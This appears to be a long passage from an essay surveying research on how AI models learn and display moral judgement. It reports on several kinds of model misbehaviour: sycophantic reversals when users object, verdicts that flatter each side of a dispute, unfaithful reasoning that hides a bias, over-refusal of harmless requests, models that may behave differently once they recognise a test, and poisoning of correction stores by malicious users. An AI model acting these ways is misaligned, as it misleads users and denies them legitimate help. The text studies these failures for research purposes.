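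Friedrich and colleagues tested the system on moral questions from the Norm Bank, the collection that Delphi had learned from. They used other items from the Norm Bank to stand in for corrections from users:

| Corrections available | Verdicts matching the Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 398,468 (all) | 86% |
| 29,825 (selected) | 86% |
| 32,912 (selected, with gaps filled) | 91% |

The smaller collections did well because they were better chosen. Friedrich and colleagues cut the collection from 398,468 items to 29,825 by keeping only those that led to correct answers on a separate set of questions. They then added about 3,000 items to cover questions for which the system had found nothing relevant. The result supports the idea that a few well-chosen corrections can help more than many random ones. But 30,000 is still far more than any child gets, and no actual users took part. The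 Norm Bank also contains many rewordings, so some corrections may have been near-copies of the test questions.

The system can take in a new case or a reversed verdict instantly. Deleting a correction removes it completely, which nobody can guarantee once a network has been trained on it. A correction can also change the answers to some related questions. The language model first answered that aircraft don't pollute the environment and are good for it. After a single correction about pollution, it changed both answers, but it sensibly ignored the correction when asked about the fastest way to New York.

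Changing a principle takes more work, because the verdicts and short statements in the collection are not linked to one another. If a user decides that honesty matters less than kindness, she has to find and rewrite every correction that assumed otherwise. Changing what counts as relevant is harder still, because a separate, fixed network measures how close sentences are in meaning. It will still rate two nursery quarrels as similar even after the staff have decided that the important difference between them is who was frightened.

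### Nine centuries of changing values

A society's norms sometimes change, and a model trained on earlier moral judgements will then be out of date even if no one made a mistake. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can keep up with such changes, or even anticipate them.

"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" used 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each of the nine centuries, it trained two versions of the Llama 3 model on that century's text to stand in for the people of the time. It described each model's values with 19 numbers, based on the model's answers to about 5,000 questions about moral dilemmas and views of the world. A separate model, the learner, then received the stand-ins' preferences century by century.

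In one task, the learner had to match the values of the current century. In another, it scored higher the closer it came to the values of later centuries. In the last, the stand-ins also learned from the learner, so a learner that only repeated their views could slow them down.

Qiu and colleagues compared a learner that updates on each century's preferences as they arrive with one that projects recent trends forward and trains on the projection. With a training method called DPO, simple updating scored 7.03 at matching current values, where a perfect match in all nine centuries would score 9. It also got slightly closer to future values than projection did, scoring 31.7 against projection's best of 31.3. With RLHF, a different method, the most elaborate form of projection beat simple updating at both tasks. Qiu and colleagues attribute its unexpected advantage in matching current values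 to more stable training. When the stand-ins could learn too, projection scored slightly higher than simple updating, 39.0 against 38.6.

These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that a model can predict moral change, and Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They also acknowledge that their stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. This must be partly because every stand-in began as Llama 3, so even the model representing the thirteenth century had been trained on text about the abolition of slavery before it was trained on historical text.

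The scoring also raises a philosophical problem. Qiu and colleagues didn't want to assume which changes were improvements, so they measured progress by closeness to later values. A learner that correctly predicted a century of growing cruelty would therefore get a high score for progress. By following a trend in people's values, a learner can find out what they will approve of, but Hume's question of how an "ought" can follow from an "is" still applies to those future opinions.

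Qiu and colleagues ran the experiment because they worry about value lock-in, in which AI systems learn people's present values and, by repeating them, make them harder to change. Suppose that 60% of a country's parents approve of making children stand in the corner, and a popular chatbot gives the majority's view to everyone who asks. If the chatbot persuades a tenth of the parents who don't yet approve each year, 76% will approve after five years and 86% after ten. A developer who retrains it on the latest opinions will see growing support for its answer, even though nobody has learned anything new about the punishment.

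Tianyi Qiu, Max Kleiman-Weiner and others looked for such a feedback loop in 2025, using simulations and records of real conversations with GPT models. In the conversations, the diversity of what users wrote about dropped suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower. A feedback loop would produce this drop, but new versions could also cause it by attracting different users or encouraging different uses.

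### Giving in and learning

A learner must be able to change its verdicts to benefit from correction, but changing them whenever anybody objects is no better than never changing them. Language models have tended to give way too easily. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that one early model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of factual questions when a user expressed doubt about its answer. Moral verdicts can also shift to suit the user. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models accounts of the same moral conflict from either side. In 48% of cases, the models told each side that it was not in the wrong.

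People also give in to social pressure. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth, after several others had followed his instructions to give the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time, though people who judged the lines alone were almost always right. Later experiments found that a group's opinion can also shift people's judgements about moral dilemmas. The percentages for people and models don't measure the same thing, but Asch's participants faced a unanimous group, while the model gave in to one person who offered no argument.

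Asch's participants conformed much less when they could write their answers privately, so many who conformed in public had presumably not changed their minds. When a model drops its verdict in a conversation, the next user will normally get the original verdict. A tester could check whether the model learned anything even within that conversation by following up with related cases that don't mention the user's opinion. A model that has learned why the boy was entitled to take back his own truck should also judge that a girl may take back her own coat.

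A user's objection is some evidence that a moral verdict is wrong. Suppose a model's verdicts are right 90% of the time, and that users object to 80% of its wrong verdicts and 40% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection lowers the odds that the verdict is right from 9:1 to 4.5:1. The model should check its reasoning, but the verdict is still about 82% likely to be right, so reversing it at every objection would usually make things worse. If the same user objects again in capital letters, the odds hardly change, since an annoyed user would probably do that whether the verdict was right or wrong. By contrast, "The truck was his" supplies a fact that bears on the verdict, no matter who says it or how often.

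A sensible learner would therefore consider both what an objection says and where it came from, but it could still be misled. The user may be lying about the truck, and a model usually has no way to check. Friedrich and colleagues warn that a malicious user could store a correction with its verdict reversed, and their system would retrieve it as readily as an honest one. In training, the source of an example is often unknown. The demonstrations that broke the Charter, for instance, could have been sabotage or a genuine change of company policy.

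Learners can also use what they already believe to judge a correction. Someone told that it's fine to poison the fish should doubt the speaker before she doubts her own view of poisoning. But this test is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it. The claim that slavery is wrong conflicted with many other things a slaveholder was sure of, so it would have looked to him like a corruption of his moral judgement.

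Friedrich and colleagues suggest that users should not be able to change some of a model's values, and that changing them should require an organised update of the model itself. This would stop a prankster from teaching the nursery's program to approve of punishments harsher than being sent to the corner. It would also prevent the new member of staff, who has noticed that the corner makes children cry, from correcting the program unless whoever controls the updates is willing to listen to her.

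## Do language models respond to moral reasons or to surface features?

Suppose the new member of staff asks a chatbot whether a child who wets himself should stand in the corner. It answers that he shouldn't, because shaming a child in public hurts him and won't stop the accidents. She would have given the same reason, but the chatbot's training text includes a lot of criticism of harsh punishments, so it may only be repeating what people usually write about them. She can learn more by changing the question. The verdict should change if the child gets dry trousers and a quiet word instead, but not if she only lists the options in a different order.

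### Why right answers are not enough

Julia Haas and colleagues argued for tests of this kind in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which *Nature* published in February 2026. Earlier studies had found that people think highly of models' moral explanations. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, readers could tell a model's explanations of why an act was wrong from human ones, and rated the model's more highly. Haas's co-author Joshua May, the philosopher who reviewed Nichols's book, objected in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that the studies show only moral performance, and that talk of "moral expertise" in models presumes an ability nobody has a test for.

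One obstacle to testing models' moral judgement is that they may imitate answers they have already seen, since the standard dilemmas and philosophers' responses to them are all over the internet. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases, designed to expose a model that guesses what people want to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination that makes a father his child's half-brother, as happens when a man raises a child conceived with his own father's sperm. A model that judges by surface resemblance might condemn this as incest, although nobody has slept with a relative.

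Another obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and their importance depends on the situation. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong but fine if it keeps her surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. A tester can vary relevant and irrelevant details of one scenario and check whether only the relevant ones affect the verdict. The tester should also vary the wording and format. In one experiment that Haas and colleagues cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether they chose from a list or answered briefly in their own words.

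Moral pluralism is harder to deal with, because what counts as appropriate varies between cultures and between areas of life. Delphi should have changed its verdict on eating with the left hand when the meal was in India. But a model can also change its answer to flatter people, as when it tells each side in a quarrel that it was right, so a test has to reward sensitivity to local custom while penalising flattery. Haas and colleagues think this may take a worldwide effort to write tests for particular cultures.

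### Case 1 or Case 2?

Some of the best-documented reversals come from dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. For example, the car must either continue and kill three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. Kazuhiro Takemoto put tens of thousands of these dilemmas to several language models and reported that most models' answers, like people's, favoured saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

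*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes an attempt to repeat this with Llama 2, one of the same models. The results matched until the researchers changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model then nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all its apparent preferences reversed. The original preferences had come largely from a flaw in the software that generated the dilemmas. In about three-quarters of the dilemmas that set old people against young ones, picking Case 1 saved the old, so a model that tended to pick Case 1 seemed to favour the elderly.

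The researchers corrected the flaw and tested several models on 16 versions of each dilemma, changing details such as the labels, order and punctuation. The most consistent model, a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of dilemmas. This figure makes the model look less consistent than it is, because small lapses add up over so many versions. A model that changed its answer at random in one rewording out of ten would give the same answer to all 16 only about a fifth of the time. The researchers also used a setting that makes answers partly random, so some answers would probably have changed without any rewording.

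It matters, too, which answers changed. In some of the dilemmas the options differed in only one respect:

| Only difference between the options | Dilemmas where Llama 3.1's answer changed |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| Number of lives | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Age | 59% |
| Gender | 70% |

Each figure is the share of dilemmas in which three versions of the question did not all get the same answer, averaged over seven kinds of rewording. Three coin tosses disagree 75% of the time. The model's choices between men and women were close to that level of inconsistency, but it was fairly consistent about saving more lives. Most people would say this is roughly right, because the number of lives is a reason to choose one option and gender isn't. Inconsistent answers are a sign of incompetence only when there is a reason that should have decided the answer.

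Llama 3.1 did respond to a surface feature in one of the rewordings. When the second label came before the first, its answers about how many lives to save changed in 73% of dilemmas. The researchers also gave it choices with an obvious answer, such as running over three people or swerving harmlessly around them. With options called (A) and (B), it chose correctly about 98% of the time, but this fell to 79% when (B) came before (A), even though the people on the crossing were the same.

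### The highest stage of morality

A model's explanations might reveal more than its choices. In the 1950s the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began asking boys whether Heinz, a man whose wife will die without a drug he can't afford, should steal it. Kohlberg scored their reasons, not their verdicts. He sorted the reasons into six stages: (1) fear of punishment, (2) self-interest, (3) what others expect of a good husband, (4) law and social order, (5) rights and fair agreements, and (6) universal principles such as human dignity.

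In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models Heinz's dilemma and five other classic dilemmas, then had AI judges assign each of more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The judges placed 86% of the answers at Stages 5 and 6. Kasat and colleagues roughly estimate that only about 20% of people's answers belong at those stages, and half at Stage 4. Model size made little difference, and even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned the style of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning.

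The suspicion is reasonable, because people tend to approve of answers about dignity and rights, and developers train models to give answers that people approve of. But this also means that we can't use the stages to tell a model that reasons well from one that only sounds as if it does, a problem that Kasat and colleagues partly acknowledge. The broad pattern deserves more trust than the exact figures, which are not quite consistent. The overall distribution implies an average stage of about 5.1, but the averages for the three prompt styles range from 5.2 to 5.6.

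Many psychologists doubt that Kohlberg's stages measure moral maturity even in people. Carol Gilligan objected that they ranked abstract justice above care for particular people, and later research found few people at the top stages outside Western and urban societies. We also have little reason to expect a program trained on adults' writing to reason like a typical adult in an interview. Kasat and colleagues criticise the models because their stage hardly varied across the six dilemmas, but a philosopher who appealed to principles in all six would look just as rigid.

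A more serious finding is that some models seemed to contradict themselves, appealing to high principles and then choosing as someone at Stage 3 or 4 would. The gap was widest in middling models such as Llama 4 Scout and narrowest in the largest models trained to reason. A model would be incoherent if it argued that life matters more than property and then let Heinz's wife die. But Kohlberg thought that people at any stage could argue for or against the theft, so the finding depends on a further assumption about which choices go with which stage. Kasat and colleagues propose a cleaner test that uses pairs of dilemmas in which the high-minded answer conflicts with the correct action.

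### Learning by resemblance

A model that has learned only the wording of moral talk should struggle with cases that raise the same issue in different words. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an older language model, BERT, to sort short descriptions of behaviour by the moral concern they involve. "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both belong under authority, though they share almost no words. On one collection of cases, increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 210,000 did not improve BERT's performance on new cases, and on another it helped very little. When BERT was instead trained to tell favourable statements from unfavourable ones, more examples kept helping until it was nearly always right.

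Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two larger models on 10,000 moral cases each. For at least 97% of new cases, the models gave higher probability to the verdicts on similar training cases than to those on less similar ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improves moral answers mainly through resemblances in language, and so won't carry over well to cases described differently.

The evidence that language models respond to surface features is weaker than it looks. Judging a case by its resemblance to others is not a fault in itself, and Guarini's network did something similar. It becomes a fault if the model treats cases as similar because of their wording rather than what happens in them. The experiment measured similarity using the models' internal representations, which could reflect either. Inconsistent labels may also explain some of the models' errors. Many people would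 call throwing a child out of his own birthday party unkind before they mentioned authority, and more training does not help a model predict labels that people assign inconsistently.

### Marking the reasoning

Tests that mark the reasoning as well as the verdict give a more favourable picture. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas. For each one, philosophers wrote a marking scheme of 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover. An AI judge checks a model's analysis against each point, giving more weight to the more important ones. The best models scored only about 60 to 70%.

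Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody knew what a person would have scored. The philosophers had written lists of points, while the models had written open-ended analyses, which needn't mention everything. So they gave the models the philosophers' task and had the same judge check how much of each philosopher's scheme the model's scheme covered. These are some of the results for 100 dilemmas:

| Model | Score for open-ended analysis | Coverage by the model's own scheme |
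|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 81% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average. The models' schemes contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers', on cases chosen to favour the philosophers. But GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique, and its schemes had the best ratio.

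Llama 3.2 is small enough to run on a phone, yet it covered nearly as many of the philosophers' points as Claude Opus 4.6. This is more likely because listing considerations is the easy part of moral analysis than because tiny models are almost as good at it as the best ones. A long list can cover most of what matters in a case without showing any judgement about what decides it. Zhu and Lazar distinguish writing a list from organising a sound answer, and the small models were clearly worse at organising one.

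### Picking out what matters

Kilov and colleagues also criticised most studies for using prepackaged scenarios that make the moral features obvious. In their own experiment, people and models analysed 12 written cases, and human judges who didn't know which analyses came from models rated the models' at least as good as the people's. When Kilov and colleagues buried the relevant facts in irrelevant detail, the models did worse relative to the people.

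Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes a follow-up with 1,000 cases. Models listed the morally relevant facts in each case, then did so again after the researchers added irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat or a deliberate distraction. The lists stayed much the same, except for a model with only half a billion parameters. Lazar thinks the problem of identifying morally relevant facts is basically solved for written cases. The comparison shows that the models were consistent, but it can't show that their original lists were right.

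A 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues seems to conflict with this finding. It found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the cases weren't very ambiguous. Both findings could be true, because a model could list the right facts and still give a verdict that depended on something else. Similarly, nursery staff who agree that a boy was frightened may still be harsher with him at the end of a long day.

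Pattison, Manuali and Lazar tested more directly whether reasons affect what models do. They wrote harmless requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, along with requests that a model should clearly refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, and Grok was willing to help with many of both. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing between them. A model that refuses whether or not the rule deserves respect is responding to the presence of a rule, which is a surface feature, much as the word "snatched" was for the nursery's report sorter. Lazar blames the companies' training for this and doesn't think the models lack the ability.

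Lazar's group also tested whether models' preferences were consistent. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each offering more of something good than the last, and had models choose between each statement and each of 30 unrelated ones. If saving ten dogs is better than saving five, for example, a model should choose saving ten over a new library at least as often as it chooses saving five. The best models scored between 70 and 80% for coherence, while a model that had only been pretrained scored 10%. The best models were less coherent on subjects further from their later training, where a learner most needs reasons because it has fewer familiar answers.

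All these tests use written cases. EgoNormia instead tests social norms with video filmed from a person's point of view, and models scored far below humans on it. Lazar finds many of its multiple-choice questions ambiguous. His group has labelled 190 clips for its own test, which has no human scores yet.

### Moral concepts inside the model

Researchers can also look for moral concepts in a model's internal numbers. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined seven models fresh from pretraining and a fine-tuned version of each. They used five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern they had about 200 short scenarios, and recorded the model's internal numbers as it reached the end of each one. They then calculated a direction for the concern, such as

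v(care) = average for the care scenarios − average for the other scenarios

Next they measured how far posts from Reddit lay in each direction. Posts that people had labelled as about care tended to lie further in the care direction than other posts, and the same held for all five concerns in all seven pretrained models. The directions existed before fine-tuning, which strengthened some and weakened others. The separation could be slight, because Yu and colleagues required only that a labelled post outscore another post more than 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

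To test whether the directions affect what the models do, Yu and colleagues added a multiple of v to the models' internal numbers while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, adding more of the direction steadily raised the weight the answers gave to that concern, and subtracting it lowered the weight.

This is hard to explain if the models have only memorised moral phrases. They seem to have something like a general concept of care, which they apply to new text and which influences their answers. But recognising what a case is about is not enough to judge it. Two people may both be thinking about the child's welfare and still disagree about whether sending the child to the corner is wrong. To show that a model condemns the punishment *because* it hurts the child, researchers would have to find where the model represents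 the hurt, remove only that, and see the verdict change.

### Would people pass?

People would fail some of these tests. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people. The order influenced all the groups' verdicts by similar amounts, and it influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The right answer can't depend on which dilemma came first, but people who are swayed by the order aren't always being foolish. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a footbridge may judge a bystander who flips a switch to divert a trolley more harshly in an effort to be consistent.

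People also justify verdicts after the fact. Lars Hall and colleagues asked passers-by how far they agreed with a list of moral statements. The form then secretly reversed two of the statements, so people appeared to have taken the opposite view. The participants then explained some of their answers. Most (69%) missed at least one reversal, and many argued well for a position they had rejected minutes earlier. Models can do something similar. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and defended the choice in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern.

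The fairest comparison gives people and models the same questions, as Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did in 2025 with realistic dilemmas. The models they tested had a stronger bias towards doing nothing than the people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded a question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". The people did not share this bias.

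Human performance is a reasonable standard for deciding whether a model has any moral competence. If philosophers can have it even though the order of cases affects their judgements, a few reversals can't rule it out in a machine. We may need a stricter standard for deciding how far to rely on a model. Lazar notes that institutions and other people help to keep human inconsistency in check, and machines don't yet have many such checks. A popular chatbot can also repeat the same mistake to millions of people, far more than one person's odd verdict would affect.

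### Newer models and recognisable tests

None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026. Zhu and Lazar's used the most recent, from earlier that year, while the car study used models from 2024 or before. In the car study, the larger models were already much better than the small ones at choices with an obvious answer, so newer models probably no longer make the crudest mistakes over labels. Newer models would probably still score near the top of Kohlberg's scale, but that would be little evidence of improvement, because even an 8-billion-parameter model did so. Whether models refuse to help with absurd rules depends on what each company trains them to do, and could change with any release.

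Newer models may also recognise when they are being tested. Dilemmas such as Heinz and the runaway trolley are easy to spot, and a model that spots them may take more care than it would in ordinary use. Lazar expects this to complicate a planned study of whether models would help people to evade unjust orders from illegitimate regimes. One more realistic test of what models notice, which Lazar suggests, is to give a model records of real work by AI agents in which something morally important happened, and see whether it picks that out unprompted.

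## Does moral learning need feelings, relationships and a stake in the outcome?

A model could pick out every morally important event in a record of somebody's work without minding any of them. The boy who grabbed the truck minded hearing the other child cry and having his father angry with him, and the next morning he had to go back to the nursery and find someone to play with. Some sceptics think that a machine without feelings, relationships or a stake in the outcome can't learn to judge well. Others think that it can't be responsible for what it does, a separate claim that needs different arguments.

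### Emotion and empathy

When another child's crying upsets the boy, he learns from the feeling that something has gone wrong, and he has a reason to act differently next time. Psychologists call feeling some of what another person feels affective empathy. They distinguish it from cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, which a bully needs a good deal of to know what will hurt.

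People with psychopathy seem to offer a natural test of whether moral learning needs feelings, because they tend to understand other people's feelings without sharing them. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* describes a prominent theory that not sharing these feelings keeps them from learning to avoid behaviour that distresses others.

Much of the argument has been about a task first used with children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton gives the example of a substitute teacher who tells children to jab the child next to them with a pencil when they want to speak. Three- and four-year-olds refuse such orders and explain that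 it would hurt the other child.

*Psychopaths and blame* describes a small study by the psychologist James Blair in which psychopaths failed to separate moral rules (no hitting) from conventional ones (no talking in class). They tended to say that every act was wrong no matter who allowed it. The usual explanation is that without empathy they can't see suffering as a reason that no authority can cancel, but then they should have said that hitting was acceptable when an authority allowed it. A prisoner who wanted to look reformed would also say that every act was wrong. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a version of the task designed to discourage such answers, and overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

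Other studies also suggest that people can know what is right without caring about it. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found that high levels of psychopathic traits alter moral choice but not moral judgment. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research that estimates separately how far people's answers to dilemmas depend on consequences, on moral norms and on a general preference for doing nothing. Earlier studies had made people with psychopathic traits look like utilitarians, because they more often approved of harming one person to save several. The newer research suggests that they give these answers because they are less sensitive to moral norms. It finds this consistently, and in some samples they are less sensitive to consequences too.

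Brain injuries provide stronger evidence about learning. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead, helps regulate emotion and guide decisions. According to *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, adults who suffer damage to it usually keep their language, memory and general intelligence, but become self-centred, unempathetic and bad at making decisions. They are also more willing than other people to endorse harming someone to benefit a larger number. Healthy people who endorse such harm tend to have weaker bodily reactions to moral dilemmas, and *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that patients with this brain damage show no such reaction before they endorse it.

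Injuries in childhood are more informative about how people learn, because adult patients had already been brought up when they were injured. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two people whose brains were damaged in this region before the age of ten. At 20 and 23 they lacked empathy and behaved amorally. The review also cites studies in which earlier brain damage did less harm to general thinking but more to social and moral reasoning. *The neurobiology of moral sense* adds that when the injury happens before the age of 16, attempts to correct the person's behaviour can fail repeatedly.

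These cases are few, however, and the damage affects more than empathy. The patients also take little notice of the future consequences of their decisions. A boy who can't connect today's scolding with what he does tomorrow will learn little from it, even if he feels sorry for the other child. Psychopathy also involves more than a lack of empathy. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, points out that psychopaths have serious problems with attention and impulse control, and are bad at foreseeing harm even to themselves.

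The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people lack empathy but make moral judgements, so empathy can't be necessary for moral agency. Elisa Aaltola replied that autistic people have trouble with cognitive empathy while psychopaths lack affective empathy, which would make affective empathy the kind that matters. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, isn't persuaded, because psychopaths may understand morality and choose to ignore it, or may have trouble governing their own behaviour.

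### From patients to machines

Even if no human being could learn morality without affective empathy, a machine might be able to. A deafened bat can't catch moths, but a swallow catches insects by sight. An injury removes one part from a learner whose other parts developed to work with it, so its effects are good evidence about what people depend on but poor evidence about what a learner with a different design would need.

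A learner still needs some way to perceive what it is learning about, so anyone who thinks a machine can do without feelings should explain what would replace them. Railton suggests that a machine could model other people's inner states from their behaviour, then give their goals weight for their own sake when comparing possible actions. It would not have to relive anyone's experience.

Learning to predict what other people want doesn't by itself make a machine give weight to their welfare. In the terms of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' theory, a machine could predict exactly how much Ada's brother would enjoy the sweet and still set the weight on his welfare at zero. Some people with psychopathic traits may be in roughly that position. Semler thinks a machine without consciousness could still want others to be well off, and might have fewer selfish desires than people do because it would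 get no pleasure from satisfying them. Developers can train a model to act as though other people's welfare mattered to it, but the fish recipes showed how hard it is to be sure that such training works in every situation.

*Impact of Psychopathy* argues that standard moral dilemmas mostly test abstract principles, which people can reason about in words. A person can therefore do well on them without the emotional response that would stop him from frightening someone. A language model does all its reasoning with words or the numbers that represent them, so its good answers to dilemmas are weak evidence of how it will act.

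### A body that can be hurt

Parents often ask a child, "How would you feel if he did that to you?" The question works best if the same thing has happened to the child, because he then knows from experience the pain he is supposed to avoid causing.

Researchers can test whether people need to have felt pain to respond to it in others by studying the few people who are born unable to feel it. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that two brain regions that respond to both one's own pain and other people's still respond when these people watch others being hurt. They also use additional regions, which suggests that they may partly work out the other person's pain by taking that person's perspective. *Walking a fine line* describes brain-imaging studies by Danziger and colleagues in which some of these responses were stronger in the patients who scored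 higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy. *Pain suffering and the self* draws a similar conclusion from people born without a limb, who find pictures of injuries to that limb distressing.

Patients who have never felt physical pain can still be moved by other people's, but they have presumably been frightened, lonely and sad. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that competent moral agents need some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, though they don't need to have felt every kind. Semler replies that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without having any idea what its suffering is like. That doesn't quite answer Véliz, because these people know what their own suffering is like. Semler concedes that nothing in existence has moral understanding without any consciousness, which makes the possibility of such understanding speculative.

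A machine could learn a lot about injuries from medical records and from what people say about being hurt. It is harder to test whether it would understand their importance, because nobody can find and question a person who has never felt anything.

### People who stay around

In a lasting relationship, somebody notices when the learner repeats a mistake. The boy's father remembers the truck when he comments on the knife, and can explain how the two cases differ. Affection also gives the boy a reason to put up with being corrected.

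Railton thinks that learning from people has to start with trust. An infant who relied on nobody until she had evidence that they were reliable would never get that evidence. Infants instead trust people by default and become more selective about whom they trust with experience. In their second year, they will try to help even a stranger who is failing at a task, without encouragement or the promise of a reward. After working with a new partner, toddlers tend to share what the two gained.

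It is less clear how good the relationships have to be. Railton says in the interview that infants in very difficult circumstances still become cooperative, partly because they need other people's help so badly. With the wrong incentives, they may also learn that nobody can be trusted. Keeping a record of its dealings with someone could give a machine part of what a relationship provides, but it wouldn't make the machine care about losing that person's good opinion.

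Blame is one way other people make a lesson matter, and it also carries information. When the boy hears "You knew he was playing with it", he learns that what he knew makes a difference, which a smack would not teach him. When his father forgives him, he gets another chance to show what he has learned. To find out whether blame itself is necessary, researchers would have to compare children whose parents minded what they did with children whose parents explained it just as well but didn't mind. This would be hard to do because few parents could go on explaining without minding for long.

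The information in blame can be put into words for a language model. The hurt of being blamed may be less necessary for a machine than for a child, at least during training, because a child who doesn't care about a scolding can ignore it, whereas training adjusts a network's weights regardless.

Living with the results of a decision gives people feedback, but they can also learn from outcomes that don't affect them, as people did in Maier and colleagues' experiment. Chatbots often don't learn the outcome at all. If one advises a woman to tell her sister about an affair, the conversation will usually end before anyone knows whether that was wise. Developers could collect the outcomes, but somebody would still have to decide which were good. A personal stake also keeps people careful when nobody is correcting them, and the woman has one because she will keep seeing her sister.

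### A shared form of life

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) asks only whether a machine could reliably do the right thing, not whether it could be a full moral agent. He thinks reliably doing the right thing requires moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter and how. Like McDowell, he doubts that anyone could write this skill down as a set of rules. One reason is that people owe things to particular friends because of a history they share with nobody else.

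A neural network can learn without written rules, but the examples it learns from fit many different lessons. Graff, drawing on Wittgenstein and the philosopher Stanley Cavell, argues that people who learn from the same few examples usually apply them to new cases in the same way because they share a form of life. Before teaching starts, children already look where a finger points and feel pain at the things that hurt their parents. Upbringing adds more shared habits. A network in training gets only a label, but these habits let a child tell from her mother's tone and choice of example why what she did was wrong.

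Graff imagines a care robot looking after a forgetful patient who must not eat gluten. It learns from examples to step in when he tries to buy bread. Then gluten-free bread comes on the market, and the robot stops him from buying that too. A human carer would have understood that the purpose of stepping in was to protect his health. Programmers could retrain the robot with more examples, but Graff thinks they could not tell whether it now understood that purpose.

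Graff accepts that a machine could in principle do the right thing as often as a good person, or more often, but he objects that nobody could know this in advance. When we decide whether to trust a person's judgement, we consider her reasons, how she gives them and how she responds to correction. These signs mean something to us because her body and upbringing are similar to ours. Graff thinks that with a machine we have only statistics about past cases. Image-recognition networks with very good records have mistaken a panda for a gibbon after changes to the picture that made no real difference to human eyes.

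Part of this argument has dated quickly. Graff says that we can't ask a network to imagine a situation from somebody else's point of view, but anyone can now ask a chatbot to do that. They can also tell it why the patient avoids gluten and discuss the new bread with it. The chatbot was trained on text by people who share the form of life that Graff describes, so it has learned a lot about that life indirectly.

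Graff's doubt about the evidence has held up better. When a child says "I see your point", it is a fairly good sign of understanding, but a model trained to please people very easily produces the same words. However, researchers can test a model in ways they can't test a person. They can change one detail in thousands of cases, or alter the model's internal numbers, and check whether its verdicts change. Graff gives good reasons not to rely on a clean record, but he doesn't show that tests like these could never be enough.

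Graff would also let machines make some moral decisions. Personal relationships matter less when someone acts for a public body, where it would be wrong to favour a friend. In disaster triage, when there are too many patients to treat at once, most countries already use formal procedures such as checklists. Graff would be much more careful where officials need discretion. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of child benefit fraud, mostly because of innocent administrative mistakes. Several politicians and journalists concluded that officials had relied too much on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to consider individual cases.

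Graff offers these as rules of thumb. Driving calls for discretion, for example, but self-driving cars might still be worth having if they saved enough lives. His view gives only limited support to the idea of machines learning morality, because even in these restricted areas he trusts programmed rules, perhaps with some learning added, more than a system that learned everything from examples.

### A moral upbringing for machines

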